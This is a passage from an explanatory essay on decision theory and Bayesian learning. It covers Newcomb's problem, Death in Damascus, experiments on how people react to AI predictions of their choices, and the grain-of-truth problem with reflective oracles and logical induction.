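If a rational change of belief doesn't need a statable proposition, radical probabilists need another way to distinguish candlelight from hypnosis. Without assuming anything about what causes a change of credence, Skyrms asked when a person can coherently regard it as learning. His answer was essentially the reflection principle. On this view, the principle describes the changes that a person regards in advance as learning, rather than requiring her to trust every later opinion. The shopkeeper trusts the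 credences she will have after looking at the cloth, but the investor doesn't trust those she will have after visiting the workshop.

A strict conditionalizer can reply that the shopkeeper did learn a proposition, namely that the cloth looked a certain way to her, and that we left it out of the list of things she has credences about. This reply treats her change of credences as the result of conditionalizing in a larger space of possibilities. Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell asked when a change of credences could have come about this way. *Superconditioning* (2024) builds on their work and shows that a shift from a prior to a set of possible later credences can be represented this way exactly when it satisfies a generalized form of the reflection principle.

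The two camps should therefore agree about the investor. Her possible later credences are 0.9 and 1/90. If both came from conditionalizing, their expected value would have to be 0.1, which requires a 10% chance of ending at 0.9. She puts that chance at 28%, so no hidden proposition can make all her possible changes count as learning from her own point of view.

An agent may still find it hard to judge in advance whether a change in her beliefs counts as learning. Briggs imagines an agnostic who expects that studying at a certain university, where the professors think people may choose what to believe, will give her a credence of 0.9 that God exists. She should defer to that later credence if she thinks the university would teach her to notice evidence she now misses, but disregard it if she thinks the university would merely corrupt her standards. A radical probabilist can let her make this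 judgement without listing the evidence she might acquire, but then nobody else can check the evidence for her the way the colleague did for the investor.

The test is also much weaker after the event. The investor's possible credences failed it because their average was wrong, but once she has come home she has only one credence to check. Conditionalizing on a finding 81 times as likely if the engine works as if it doesn't would also raise her credence from 0.1 to 0.9, and if the inventor did hypnotize her, she may well remember such a finding.

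## How does being predicted change what an agent believes and chooses?

The mother who hid the birthday presents had already predicted where her daughter would look. Philosophers have studied situations like the daughter's mainly through two puzzles. In both, a predictor has already acted, and the agent doesn't know what it predicted, but her own inclination is evidence about the prediction.

### Newcomb's problem

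The philosopher Robert Nozick published the older puzzle in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) gives the usual version. A player sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing. She can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to one-box, or left that box empty if it expected her to two-box.

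Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice people make. *Evidential decision theory* judges an option by what is likely to be true if the agent takes it:

one-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000
two-boxing: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000

*Causal decision theory* judges an option by what it would cause. The player's choice can't change what is in the opaque box. If c is her credence that the box is full, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × c, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever c is.

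Her inclination still affects what c should be. If she notices that she favours taking both boxes, she has learned something that the predictor probably foresaw. Let x be her credence that she will two-box. Then

c = 0.9(1 − x) + 0.1x = 0.9 − 0.8x

An undecided agent should think the box equally likely to be full or empty. If she is sure that she will two-box, her credence that it is full should be 10%. The essay *Can you control the past?* points out that it is ambiguous whether causal decision theory tells an agent to update in this way before she acts. In Newcomb's problem, her choice is the same either way. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) explains that a causal theorist who becomes more confident that she will take both boxes becomes more pessimistic about what she will find, but taking only one box doesn't look any better to her.

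Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the right choice obvious, but that people split almost evenly over which choice it is. According to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% of professional philosophers in a 2020 survey favoured two-boxing and 31.2% favoured one-boxing.

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, argues against the evidential theory using smaller sums. One box always holds $1, and the second holds $10 or nothing. Mary types her choice into a computer and then sees what is in the boxes before anyone carries out her instruction. She is an evidential theorist, so at first she prefers one-boxing, because she expects it to bring her $9 rather than $2. But whether she then sees $10 or nothing in the second box, she will wish she had chosen both. Arntzenius holds that a rational person should not be able to foresee that merely learning more will reverse her preference,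 a requirement he models on van Fraassen's reflection principle. A causal theorist meets this requirement because she prefers both boxes all along.

An evidential theorist can reply that this regret is minor compared with her extra winnings. In 100 games, she would collect about $900 and wish she had $100 more, while a causal theorist would collect about $200 and have no regrets.

### Death in Damascus

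Gibbard and Harper (1978) took the other puzzle from an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that he had expected to meet him there. In Gibbard and Harper's version, Death predicted weeks ago which city the man would be in tomorrow and wrote it in his appointment book. The man dies only if he is in that city tomorrow.

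Suppose these predictions are 90% accurate. If the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo is x, his credence that Death will be there should be

0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.8x

At first he thinks Death expects him to stay in Damascus, so he leans towards Aleppo. When x reaches 0.8, his credence that Death will be in Aleppo is 0.74. His chance of surviving would then be 26% in Aleppo and 74% in Damascus, so he has reason to stay. If he comes to lean just as strongly towards Damascus, Aleppo will look safer again. His inclination changes which option looks better, whereas in Newcomb's problem the player's inclination changes only how much money she expects.

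The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a process in which an agent keeps shifting towards whichever option currently looks better. Suppose that at each step the man changes his credence that he will go to Aleppo by the difference between his chances of survival in the two cities. Starting from 80%, his credence moves to 32, 61, 44, 54 and 48%, and eventually settles at 50%. He then thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so he has no reason to lean further either way. Armendt notes that if the man adjusted his credence continuously, he would reach this point without swinging back and forth. If he instead became certain at each step that he would go to the safer-looking city, he would keep changing his mind forever.

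The balance is at one half only because the two cities are equally attractive. Suppose survival is worth 100 units to him and the journey to Aleppo is worth −10. Deliberation then settles where his credence that he will go is about 44% and his credence that Death is in Aleppo is 45%. At that point, the slightly better chance of survival in Aleppo exactly makes up for the journey.

An evidential theorist would stay in Damascus without wavering. She thinks she has a 10% chance of surviving in either city, so, as the Alignment Forum's article *Death in Damascus* explains, she chooses the one where she will be more comfortable. Staying saves her the journey.

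Deliberating further after a first calculation matters because leaning toward an act can change an agent's beliefs about its outcome. Andy Egan's objection to causal decision theory provides an example. Mary is a trained shot who is considering killing a rival. Hitting him would be worth 10 to her, missing −10 and not shooting 0. But most people who attempt such murders have a brain lesion that also makes them miss. Mary thinks she probably won't shoot, and so probably doesn't have the lesion. According to causal decision theory, she should therefore shoot, which Egan finds irrational. Armendt replies that this follows only from her initial beliefs. Once she is inclined to shoot, she should suspect that she has the lesion, and the theory then implies that she shouldn't shoot. He says a rational choice should use all the relevant beliefs she has when she makes it.

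### What to do when the options are tied

Deliberation leaves the man in Damascus without a decision. Armendt thinks the man may then pick either city, as with any tie. Arntzenius describes the end of deliberation as a mixed decision between the two. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that in many cases this account relies on a mistaken way of calculating expected utility, and tentatively prefers a similar account by James Joyce. Schwarz asks whether being undecided is a special state of mind, which some chance process then resolves, or just having equal credences in the two options.

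The man's prospects are also worse than the tie suggests. He gives himself a 50% chance of surviving in each city, yet he should be 90% sure that he will die, because Death has probably foreseen whichever choice he makes. He would do better to toss a coin that Death can't predict, since about 50 of every 100 people who did so would survive, compared with about 10 of every 100 who chose for themselves.

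Arif Ahmed argued against causal decision theory by supposing that the coin costs a little money. A causal theorist who gives each city a 50% chance of being safe sees no point in paying for a coin that also gives her a 50% chance. The blog post *Dicing with death* replies that this argument ignores deliberation, since a causal theorist who resolved to stay in Damascus would immediately prefer Aleppo. But it adds that she seems to be stable only when she is exactly undecided between the cities and certain she won't toss the coin. She still forgoes a large improvement in her odds, so much of Ahmed's objection remains.

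*Cheating Death in Damascus* argues that problems of this kind refute both causal and evidential decision theory. It proposes a third, *functional decision theory*, in which the agent considers what its decision procedure should output, given that an accurate predictor has in effect already worked out what that procedure does.

### Can a person predict a choice she is still making?

The calculations above assume that an agent can have a credence about what she will do. Wolfgang Spohn argued in the 1970s that a theory of decision should not assign probabilities to acts under the agent's control. Isaac Levi defended a similar view, known by the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". If an agent is already certain that she will take both boxes, it is hard to see what she still has to decide.

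They also appealed to bets. Suppose a diner is 30% confident that she will order fish. On the usual account, she should consider 30p a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if she orders it. But if she doesn't much mind what she eats, she can buy the ticket for 90p, order fish and collect the pound. The price she will pay reflects how easily she can win the bet, and doesn't reveal how likely she thought she was to order fish before anyone offered her the ticket.

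James Joyce and Alan Hájek defend assigning credences to one's own acts. The diner's ticket may show only that a bet is a bad way to measure such a credence, because the bet changes it. People also seem to make such predictions all the time. A man who has broken every diet he ever started can be fairly sure, while still deciding, that he will order dessert. Joyce accepts that these beliefs are unusual. An agent who regards herself as free need not match them to her past record, since her decision can make them true. David Velleman describes a similar case, in which a woman would go for a walk if she believed that she would.

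Death in Damascus provides another argument for having credences about one's own choices. If the man thinks the predictions are 90% accurate, his credence about where Death is determines his credence about where he will go. For example, a credence of 0.74 that Death is in Aleppo commits him to a credence of 0.8 that he will go there. Without a credence about where he will go, he could say only that the probability of Death being in Aleppo is between 0.1 and 0.9, and he couldn't use causal decision theory to work out which city is safer. Evidential decision theory avoids this difficulty because it uses only the probability that Death is in each city given that the man goes there.

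### Doing the opposite of what was predicted

Neither predictor tells the agent what it has predicted. If one did, she could prove it wrong, like a child who turns right when told she will turn left. Michael Scriven argued in 1965 that someone who wants to defy a prediction doesn't need to hear it, because she can take the data the predictor used, work out what it will predict and do something else. He concluded that some human behaviour is unpredictable in principle.

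David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed that both parties could finish their calculations. Suppose the predictor has to simulate everything a person thinks, so it needs an hour more computing time than she uses. To defy the prediction, she has to reproduce the predictor's reasoning, so she needs an hour more than it uses. Either could succeed with enough time, but they can't both have an hour more than the other. Scriven's argument therefore doesn't show that a person can defy a much more capable predictor that keeps its prediction to itself.

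If the predictor announces its answer, the agent no longer needs any computing power to defy it. The philosopher Jenann Ismael has discussed *counterpredictive devices*, which take a prediction about themselves as input and do the opposite. A lamp could be one, if typing "on" kept it off and typing "off" switched it on. Even someone who knew all the physics couldn't type in a correct prediction, because her typing is one of the causes of what the lamp does. She could still write a correct prediction on paper and leave it in her pocket. The lamp needs no free will and may obey deterministic laws.

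Death faces the same limit. According to the Alignment Forum article, he can't always truthfully warn people that a natural death is approaching. Suppose a man will die tomorrow if he stays in Damascus, but would flee to safety in Aleppo if warned. Any warning would then be false. Death could truthfully warn only someone who would stay anyway or who would also die in Aleppo. The article therefore raises the question of how Death decides whom to warn. If he gives only warnings that will come true, a man who hears one learns something about how he will respond.

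### Telling people that an AI has predicted them

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested how people behave in a small version of Newcomb's problem in four preregistered online studies with 1,305 participants. In the box games, Box A held $1 and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Participants learned that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that Box B held $3 only if it had predicted they would take Box B alone. They didn't know how accurate the AI was. The AI actually made no predictions. The researchers had fixed its answers in advance, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only Box B.

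In Study 1, half of the 200 participants saw a robot whose eyes followed their cursor, and the other half saw a wheel that supposedly filled Box B at random. Study 2, with 601 participants, compared an AI with a random generator. Some people in the AI group first exchanged messages with a chatbot that asked about their purchases and attitude to risk, then claimed to know what they would do next. This conversation made no significant difference.

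Study 3 used three hypothetical situations and 303 participants. In one, a job applicant has interviewed at a company that makes offers only to people it predicts won't interview elsewhere. The company has already decided, and the applicant must choose whether to accept an interview with another company. Declining that interview corresponds to one-boxing.

| Study | Random process or no prediction | AI prediction | Human expert's prediction |
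|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 26.0% one-boxed | 41.0% | – |
| Study 2, no interaction | 15.3% | 45.0% | – |
| Study 2, with interaction | 15.3% | 42.0% | – |
| Study 3, hypothetical situations | 10.6% | 26.7% | 36.6% |

Combining Studies 1 and 2, Naito and Shirado found that an AI prediction multiplied the odds of one-boxing by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70), but the odds roughly doubled in Study 1 and quadrupled in Study 2. The paper's statement that over 40% of participants treated the AI as a predictive authority is too strong, because some of them would have one-boxed without the prediction. The proportion who one-boxed rose by 15 percentage points in Study 1 and by about 28 in Study 2.

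Each one-boxer gave up a dollar, receiving $3 instead of $4 if the AI always predicted one-boxing, or nothing instead of $1 if it always predicted two-boxing. About 43% of people one-boxed, so average earnings were between 10.7% and 42.9% lower than if everyone had taken both boxes, depending on the AI's prediction.

The stronger response to human experts in Study 3 suggests that the effect isn't specific to AI. Some participants said they distrusted AI or would rather have a person decide. The choices were hypothetical, and no one lost money by declining an interview.

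### Were they reasoning evidentially?

Naito and Shirado think the AI prediction moved people from causal towards evidential reasoning. If p is the AI's accuracy, an evidential reasoner should one-box when

3p > 1 + 3(1 − p)

which means that p must be above 2/3, or 66.7%. (With Newcomb's usual sums, 50.05% would be enough.) But participants in the AI conditions of Study 2 thought, on average, that it would predict their choice correctly about 62% of the time. At that accuracy, one-boxing is worth $1.86 and two-boxing $2.14, so even an evidential reasoner should take both boxes.

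One-boxers and two-boxers did not differ significantly in how much confidence they reported in the AI. If the average hid a group with much more faith in the AI, one would expect one-boxers to report greater confidence.

Another possibility remains because the survey asked how often the AI would predict the choice the participant had made, but not how often it would be right about people who made the other choice. If a one-boxer thought the AI would correctly predict 62% of one-boxers and 75% of two-boxers, she would expect to earn more by one-boxing ($1.86) than by two-boxing ($1.75). The results don't show that many participants believed this.

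Some participants' comments suggest that they were confused. One reasoned that the AI would see her as averse to risk, so she did the opposite of what it would expect. But if the AI had predicted that she would play it safe and take both boxes, Box B was empty, and she would get nothing by taking it alone. People who liked taking risks were more likely to one-box. People who scored higher on a test of AI literacy were also more likely to one-box, so ignorance of AI doesn't seem to explain the effect.

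Naito and Shirado also fitted statistical models to the choices. A mixture of causal and evidential reasoning fitted slightly better than evidential reasoning alone, and considerably better than causal reasoning alone. The estimated weight on evidential reasoning was 0.68 with the AI and 0.44 with the random generator, but the estimated probability that the weight was really higher with the AI was only 83%. The experiments are good evidence that mentioning an AI prediction changes people's choices, but much weaker evidence that it does so by making them reason as evidential decision theorists.

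### A fixed prediction that became more accurate

In Study 4, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result of each. The AI always predicted one-boxing for about half of them and two-boxing for the rest. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its prediction for each person never changed.

The improvement came mainly from the group for whom the AI always predicted two-boxing. One-boxing in that group fell to 30.6% by the final round. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, and the AI's prediction did help bring about the behaviour it described, but in an ordinary way, by leaving Box B empty. Anyone who keeps finding a box empty has a good reason to take the dollar in the other one. Estimates of the AI's accuracy did rise in this group, by about one percentage point a round, while they fell slightly in the other group. But an evidential reasoner who trusts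 the AI more has a stronger reason to one-box, so growing trust in its accuracy can't explain why people stopped. An onlooker who saw only the AI's improving record might conclude that it was learning to predict people.

The final rate of 30.6% was twice the rate with the random generator in Study 2. Naito and Shirado take this to show that the effect survived five failed predictions in a row. But participants had seen at most four results before their fifth choice, and only those who had one-boxed every time had seen the AI fail in all four.

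### When people see the prediction

These participants never saw the AI's prediction before choosing, so they couldn't deliberately defy it. In *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024) did show people a real prediction of how generous they would be in a *dictator game*, in which one player divides a sum of money with a stranger who has no say. The researchers trained a program on about 15,700 earlier decisions to predict from details such as age, education and income whether a person would give away 0–25%, 25–50% or 50–100% of the money. It was right about 62% of the time in tests, compared with 33% for a random guess among the three ranges.

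The researchers expected people to move away from what the program predicted. Their reasoning partly resembles the evidential theory. If people enjoy believing that they have free will, and regard a correct prediction as evidence that they don't, then someone who was about to do what the program predicted can gain a little comfort by doing something else.

Among the 754 participants, those who received no prediction gave an average of 35.8% of the money, while those who received one directly from the program gave 31.5%, a statistically significant difference. But the predictions did not significantly change how far people's gifts fell outside the predicted range. The effect appeared mostly among people whose gifts fell within it. Of these, people who had seen the prediction directly from the program gave about 41%, and those in the group without predictions gave about 47%. One explanation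 is that a forecast of 25–50% made a smaller gift seem normal to someone who had planned to give half.

Another result makes it doubtful that reading the prediction was the whole cause. Some participants learned that a human expert had tested the program, found it unhelpful and decided not to show them its prediction. They gave about 29%, less than participants who saw a prediction. They may have disliked having someone else decide what they could see, or the news may have affected them in some other way.

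In an additional analysis, Gorny and colleagues found that people who scored high on *reactance*, a tendency to resist threats to their freedom, did give less than the range predicted for them. They also describe a 1975 experiment by Hannah and colleagues, in which people chose between card designs after hearing that a personality test had predicted their choices. Participants who thought the predictions were moderately or highly accurate defied them more often than those who thought they were inaccurate. Their behavior is closer to that of Scriven's contrary person, although they lost nothing by choosing the less attractive card.

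### Predicting one's own behaviour

A person can also change what she does by predicting it herself. In a study published in 1980, the psychologist Steven Sherman had callers ask people whether they would spend three hours collecting money for a cancer charity if asked. About 48% said they would. When another caller later made the request, about 31% of the people who had made predictions agreed, compared with only about 4% of a separate group who received the request without first making a prediction.

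Sherman called such prediction errors "self-erasing". The forecasts greatly overstated how well people would have behaved without making them, but were much closer to how they behaved afterwards. Presumably people predicted what they thought a decent person would do, and then found it awkward to refuse. Unlike the participants in the dictator game, they had chosen their own predictions, so living up to them did not threaten their freedom.

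Later tests have produced mixed results. In 1987 Anthony Greenwald and colleagues reported an experiment in which they asked some students to predict whether they would vote in an American presidential election. Of those students, 87% voted, compared with 62% of the others. Jennifer Smith, Alan Gerber and Anton Orlich repeated the experiment with a larger sample in 2003 and found no such increase. A 2016 analysis by Chantelle Wood and colleagues combined 116 published tests of whether asking people about their intentions or future behaviour changes what they do. The average effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small, and may be an overestimate if researchers were less likely to publish studies that found no effect.

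## Can a Bayesian model a world that contains reasoners as capable as she is?

Death had set the appointment before the man in Damascus began to deliberate, so the man was trying to work out something already settled. Two rival shopkeepers who set their prices every morning, by contrast, each study the other's past prices to predict the next one, and each knows that the other is doing the same. Neither can predict the other's price as if it were the weather, because the price each sets tomorrow depends on what that shopkeeper has learned about the other.

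Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that Bayesians can learn to predict each other. Their players repeat the same game forever and see each other's moves. A *strategy* specifies what a player will do after every possible history of moves. Each player has a prior over the other's strategies, conditionalizes on the moves and chooses a best reply to her credences. Suppose each prior contains a *grain of truth*, meaning that it gives positive probability to the other player's actual strategy. Then their forecasts eventually become accurate, and their play comes close to a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither could gain by changing only her own strategy.

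A very small grain is enough. Suppose Ann has a credence of 0.001 that Ben will always play heads, and he does. Her initial probability for any run of heads is at least 0.001, because that hypothesis alone contributes 0.001. This probability is also the product of the probabilities she gives heads in each round of the run. If she gave heads 90% or less in 66 rounds, the product would be at most 0.9⁶⁶, which is below 0.001. She can therefore give heads 90% or less in at most 65 rounds, however long they play.

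A Bayesian's forecasts can sometimes become accurate even without a grain of truth. The forecaster who used Laplace's rule started out treating every frequency of rain as equally likely, so she gave zero probability to a frequency of exactly 37%. If each day really had an independent 37% chance of rain, her forecasts would still approach 37%, because she gave weight to frequencies close to the true one.

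### A small class that works

The difficulty is finding a set of strategies that contains the best replies to priors over that same set. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting in any single round. Suppose each player thinks that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until somebody defects, and will then defect forever. Her best reply is to cooperate until she thinks the other is likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect forever. This is the kind of strategy the other player expects from her, so both priors contain a grain of truth.

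This no longer holds if we add a single familiar strategy, *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. If Ann thinks Ben may be using it, she may want to try cooperating again after a defection, which none of the original strategies ever does. Leike and colleagues write that a Bayesian usually has to be more powerful than her environment. If she considers every program that runs within a certain time, her own program will take longer than any of them. If Ann and Ben are both built this way, each will leave the other out of their prior. Michael Scriven's argument about defying a predictor failed for a similar reason.

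### Two players who miss each other

In *matching pennies*, Ann and Ben each show heads or tails. Ann wins a pound from Ben if the coins match, and he wins a pound from her if they don't. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, supposes that each player thinks the other might use one of three strategies: always heads, always tails, or a fair coin toss every round.

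Let each player give these strategies credences of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Ann expects heads with probability 0.6, so she plays heads. Ben expects the same of her, so he plays tails and wins. Here is how they continue:

| Round | Ann's forecast of heads from Ben | Ben's forecast of heads from Ann | Ann plays | Ben plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | heads | tails |
| 2 | 25% | 83% | tails | tails |
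| 3 | 17% | 50% | tails | tails |
| 4 | 10% | 50% | tails | tails |

After two rounds, Ben has seen Ann play both heads and tails. That rules out two of his three hypotheses and leaves him certain that she is tossing a coin. His two options now look equally good to him, so suppose he sticks to tails. Ann will play tails and win every round from then on. After 100 rounds he will have seen 99 tails in a row, and he will still give heads a probability of 50%.

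Ben has applied Bayes's rule correctly throughout. He is wrong because his prior gave no probability to Ann's strategy, which is to start with heads and then copy his first move forever. Her prior also left out his strategy, which is to start with tails and then always play the opposite of her first move. Each of them needed a strategy that uses what they learn, and none of the three strategies they considered does that.

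They could have avoided this if both had tossed coins throughout. But Ann is willing to toss a coin only if she sees no advantage in either side. Nachbar notes that with these three strategies, she would have to initially assign zero probability to both "always heads" and "always tails". The players would then have been in equilibrium before the first round, with nothing to learn.

### Why a larger class doesn't help

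Nachbar's theorem covers far larger sets of strategies than this one, including the set of all strategies that a finite computer program can carry out. The sets have to be what he calls *neutral*. Among other things, this means that they don't depend on the payoffs, treat the two players alike, and contain trivial variants of each of their strategies, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped.

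His argument is easiest to follow in matching pennies:

1. Take any deterministic strategy that Ben thinks Ann might use. Some strategy for Ben beats it every time, by working out what she will play and doing the opposite.
2. That strategy is only a relabelled copy of hers, so in a neutral set it is one that Ann thinks Ben might use.
3. If Ann can learn to predict every strategy she considers possible, she can learn to predict this one, and she would then stop losing to it.
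4. The strategy in step 1 never stops losing to it, so it can't be her best reply.

The argument also applies to strategies that involve coin tosses. Such a strategy is a best reply only if every deterministic strategy it might turn out to follow is also a best reply. Neutrality requires the set to include at least one of these deterministic strategies, and step 4 has already ruled that one out as a best reply.

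In matching pennies and some other well-known games, this holds however much the players care about the future. It also holds in any game where neither player has a weakly dominant strategy, if the players are impatient enough. That condition does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is always better in a single round. In his 1997 version of the result, Nachbar concluded that each player will choose "a strategy that his opponent was certain would not be played". He extended the result in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2005).

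Adding the missing best replies to the set only makes the new best reply more complicated. The players also can't consider every possible strategy, because whatever rule Ann uses to forecast Ben's moves, some strategy will defeat it, much as Oakes's opponent defeated the weather forecaster.

This doesn't contradict Kalai and Lehrer, whose result assumes that the priors contain a grain of truth. Nachbar showed that caution alone doesn't provide one. He also describes what may happen without a grain of truth in *fictitious play*, an older model in which each player forecasts from the frequencies of the other's past moves. In matching pennies the forecasts settle at 50%, although typically neither player is randomizing. In some larger games the players cycle through moves in a pattern that an outside analyst would spot immediately. The players never notice it, because each assumes that the other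 ignores past play.

### An oracle that answers at random

Instead of using a prior over strategies, Ann might try to predict what Ben will do by running his program. But if Ben's program starts by running hers, neither will ever finish. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini tries to guess which cup contains the poison by thinking about what his opponent thinks he will think.

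Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a solution in 2015 called a *reflective oracle*. It is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Does this program, given this input, output 1 with a probability greater than p?" The programs may toss coins and consult the oracle themselves. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

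That exception handles a program designed to make the oracle wrong. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability above ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be false. If the oracle answers yes with probability ½, the program outputs 1 with probability ½, which is exactly the threshold at which the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

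Ann can use the oracle to find out how likely Ben is to play heads. She asks whether the probability is above ½, then whether it is above ¼ or ¾, depending on the answer, and so on. Ten questions narrow it down to a range of about 0.001. She never runs Ben's program, so it doesn't matter that he is asking the same questions about hers.

Ann also uses the oracle to choose her move. She writes a program that outputs 1 with probability above ½ if heads is better, below ½ if tails is better, and exactly ½ if they are equally good. Then she asks the oracle whether the probability is above ½, and plays heads if the answer is yes. In a tie, the oracle's random answer decides. In a single round of matching pennies, the answers have to make both players choose heads half the time. If Ann played heads 70% of the time, Ben would always play tails. Tails would then be better for Ann too, so the oracle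 would have to answer no every time, and she would never play heads.

### What a shared oracle guarantees, and what it assumes

Leike and colleagues showed that the class of strategies that programs can carry out with such an oracle includes every computable strategy and best replies to priors over the whole class. Bayesians who use the oracle can therefore have a grain of truth about one another. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, say that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove the result for the games that Kalai and Lehrer studied. They prove that in these games, Bayesians who know the game and share the oracle will come close to an equilibrium.

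Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply to their class because the class isn't neutral in one respect. For some randomizing strategies in the class, no deterministic strategy in the class plays only moves that the randomizing one might make. For example, in round t a player can ask the oracle what the tth program on a list of all programs would do, and do the opposite. Any deterministic program on the list will disagree with this player in some round.

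The players also have to know which game they are playing. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesians who don't know that their game is matching pennies. The one who wins when the coins match keeps repeating heads, heads, tails. The other always plays heads and wins only a third of the rounds, though he could win them all by repeating tails, tails, heads. His prior makes him nearly certain that playing tails even once would end all his future rewards, so he never tries it and never finds out that he is wrong.

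*Thompson sampling* solves this problem. The player occasionally picks a hypothesis at random, with probability equal to her credence in it, and acts for a while as if she were certain of it. If every player does this with suitable priors, then in any computable game the probability that each is playing very nearly a best reply approaches 1. However, a player who does this will sometimes take actions that are worse than the alternatives by her own credences, and in some environments a single wrong move does permanent damage.

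No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. Leike and colleagues showed that one can be approximated by a program that answers more and more questions with increasing precision and backtracks whenever it finds an inconsistency. Its answers eventually settle, but the user can never be sure that they have.

A more serious problem is that all the players have to consult the same oracle. There may be many consistent sets of answers, and the oracle in effect fixes one for everyone before they start. That looks much like the prior agreement that Nachbar wanted to do without. Wyeth and colleagues admit that assuming a shared oracle is hard to justify for people in general, and suggest, more speculatively, that it might suit members of a common culture.

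The guarantee also doesn't extend to opponents more capable than Ann. An opponent who could always tell whether her forecast was above 50%, even when the oracle would have answered him at random, could do the opposite of what she expected in every round. His strategy would lie outside the class, so she would have no grain of truth about him.

### Agents who have to predict themselves

A Bayesian who is part of the world she models may also be unsure of her own future moves. Wyeth and colleagues apply their method to *Self-AIXI*, a theoretical agent that forecasts its later actions as it would anybody else's, instead of planning them. It then picks the present action with the best expected result given those forecasts. For the forecasts to be good, the agent's actual strategy must be among those it considers. Earlier work assumed this without giving an example, and the reflective oracle provides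 one. A shared oracle is a much more natural assumption here, since only one agent uses it.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) also studies Bayesian agents that predict both their observations and their own actions. Such an agent can learn about others that run similar algorithms by learning about itself. This allows some forms of cooperation that are impossible for agents that treat themselves as separate from their environment. The paper extends this to agents with a version of the very broad prior used in Solomonoff induction, and shows that they can form consistent predictions of one another. It describes these agents as idealized, and they are useful as a standard to aim at, though no one could run them.

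### Prices that no trader can exploit

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) takes a different approach, modelling a reasoner who has limited time to think. Another agent's program is a mathematical object, so what it will output is a mathematical question that she may not yet have been able to answer. Each day, a *logical inductor* publishes a price for every sentence in some formal language. A share in a sentence pays £1 if the sentence is true, and its price serves as the inductor's credence. Over time, a theorem prover settles more of the sentences.

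*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account, states the requirement that no trader whose strategy can be computed efficiently can exploit the prices. A trader exploits the prices if the possible value of her holdings grows without limit over time while her possible losses stay bounded.

Now take a sentence about the inductor itself: "The price of this sentence today is below 50p." Each day has its own version of the sentence. If the price is 40p, the sentence is true, and a trader who buys a share gains 60p. If the price is 60p, the sentence is false, and a trader who sells a share keeps the 60p. Suppose the price was below 49p, or above 51p, on infinitely many days. A trader could then bet on those days alone, waiting for each bet to be settled before making the next, and her winnings would grow forever. The requirement rules this out. The same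 argument works for any margin around 50p, so the price has to approach 50p.

At 49.99p the sentence is still true, so a share would gain about 50p. The inductor is protected because each trader's orders must change continuously with the price. Someone who buys a full share at 49.99p must also buy almost a full share at 50.01p, where she loses about 50p. Vovk and colleagues' forecaster depended on the same restriction on the sceptic's stakes. The price also can't stay just below 50p too often, because if the sentence kept coming true on 70% of days, a trader who bought it every day would grow rich.

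A logical inductor can therefore have a stable and sensible credence in a sentence designed to defeat it, but it still can't tell whether the sentence is true. Its Brier score on these sentences approaches 0.25, the same as the goalkeeper's score against a striker who decides at random.

A logical inductor isn't a Bayesian in the usual sense, because its credences change as it thinks and not only when it conditionalizes on something. The known ways of constructing one take far too much computing time to be practical. Its guarantee against exploitation concerns the long run, with no useful limit on how many mistakes it makes first, and covers only traders who compute efficiently. A predictor with much more computing power might find a pattern in its prices and profit from it indefinitely.

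### Planning for the worst of many possibilities

In Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's *infra-Bayesianism*, a hypothesis doesn't have to predict everything. One hypothesis might be that Ben plays heads in every even-numbered round, with no forecast for the odd ones. This hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions in which he plays heads in even rounds, rather than a single distribution. The agent chooses the option whose worst expected result over the set is best.

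With this hypothesis, Ann would play heads in even rounds and win them all. In odd rounds she would toss a coin, which gives her an expected gain of zero whatever Ben does, as long as he can't see the result first. She can do this even if his method of choosing in those rounds is far too complicated for her to represent. The post *Fixed points in mortal population games* calls infra-Bayesianism a possible solution to the grain of truth problem because it allows such partial models. Ann's hypotheses then need to include only some true statement about Ben's behaviour, which is a much easier requirement to meet than including his entire strategy.

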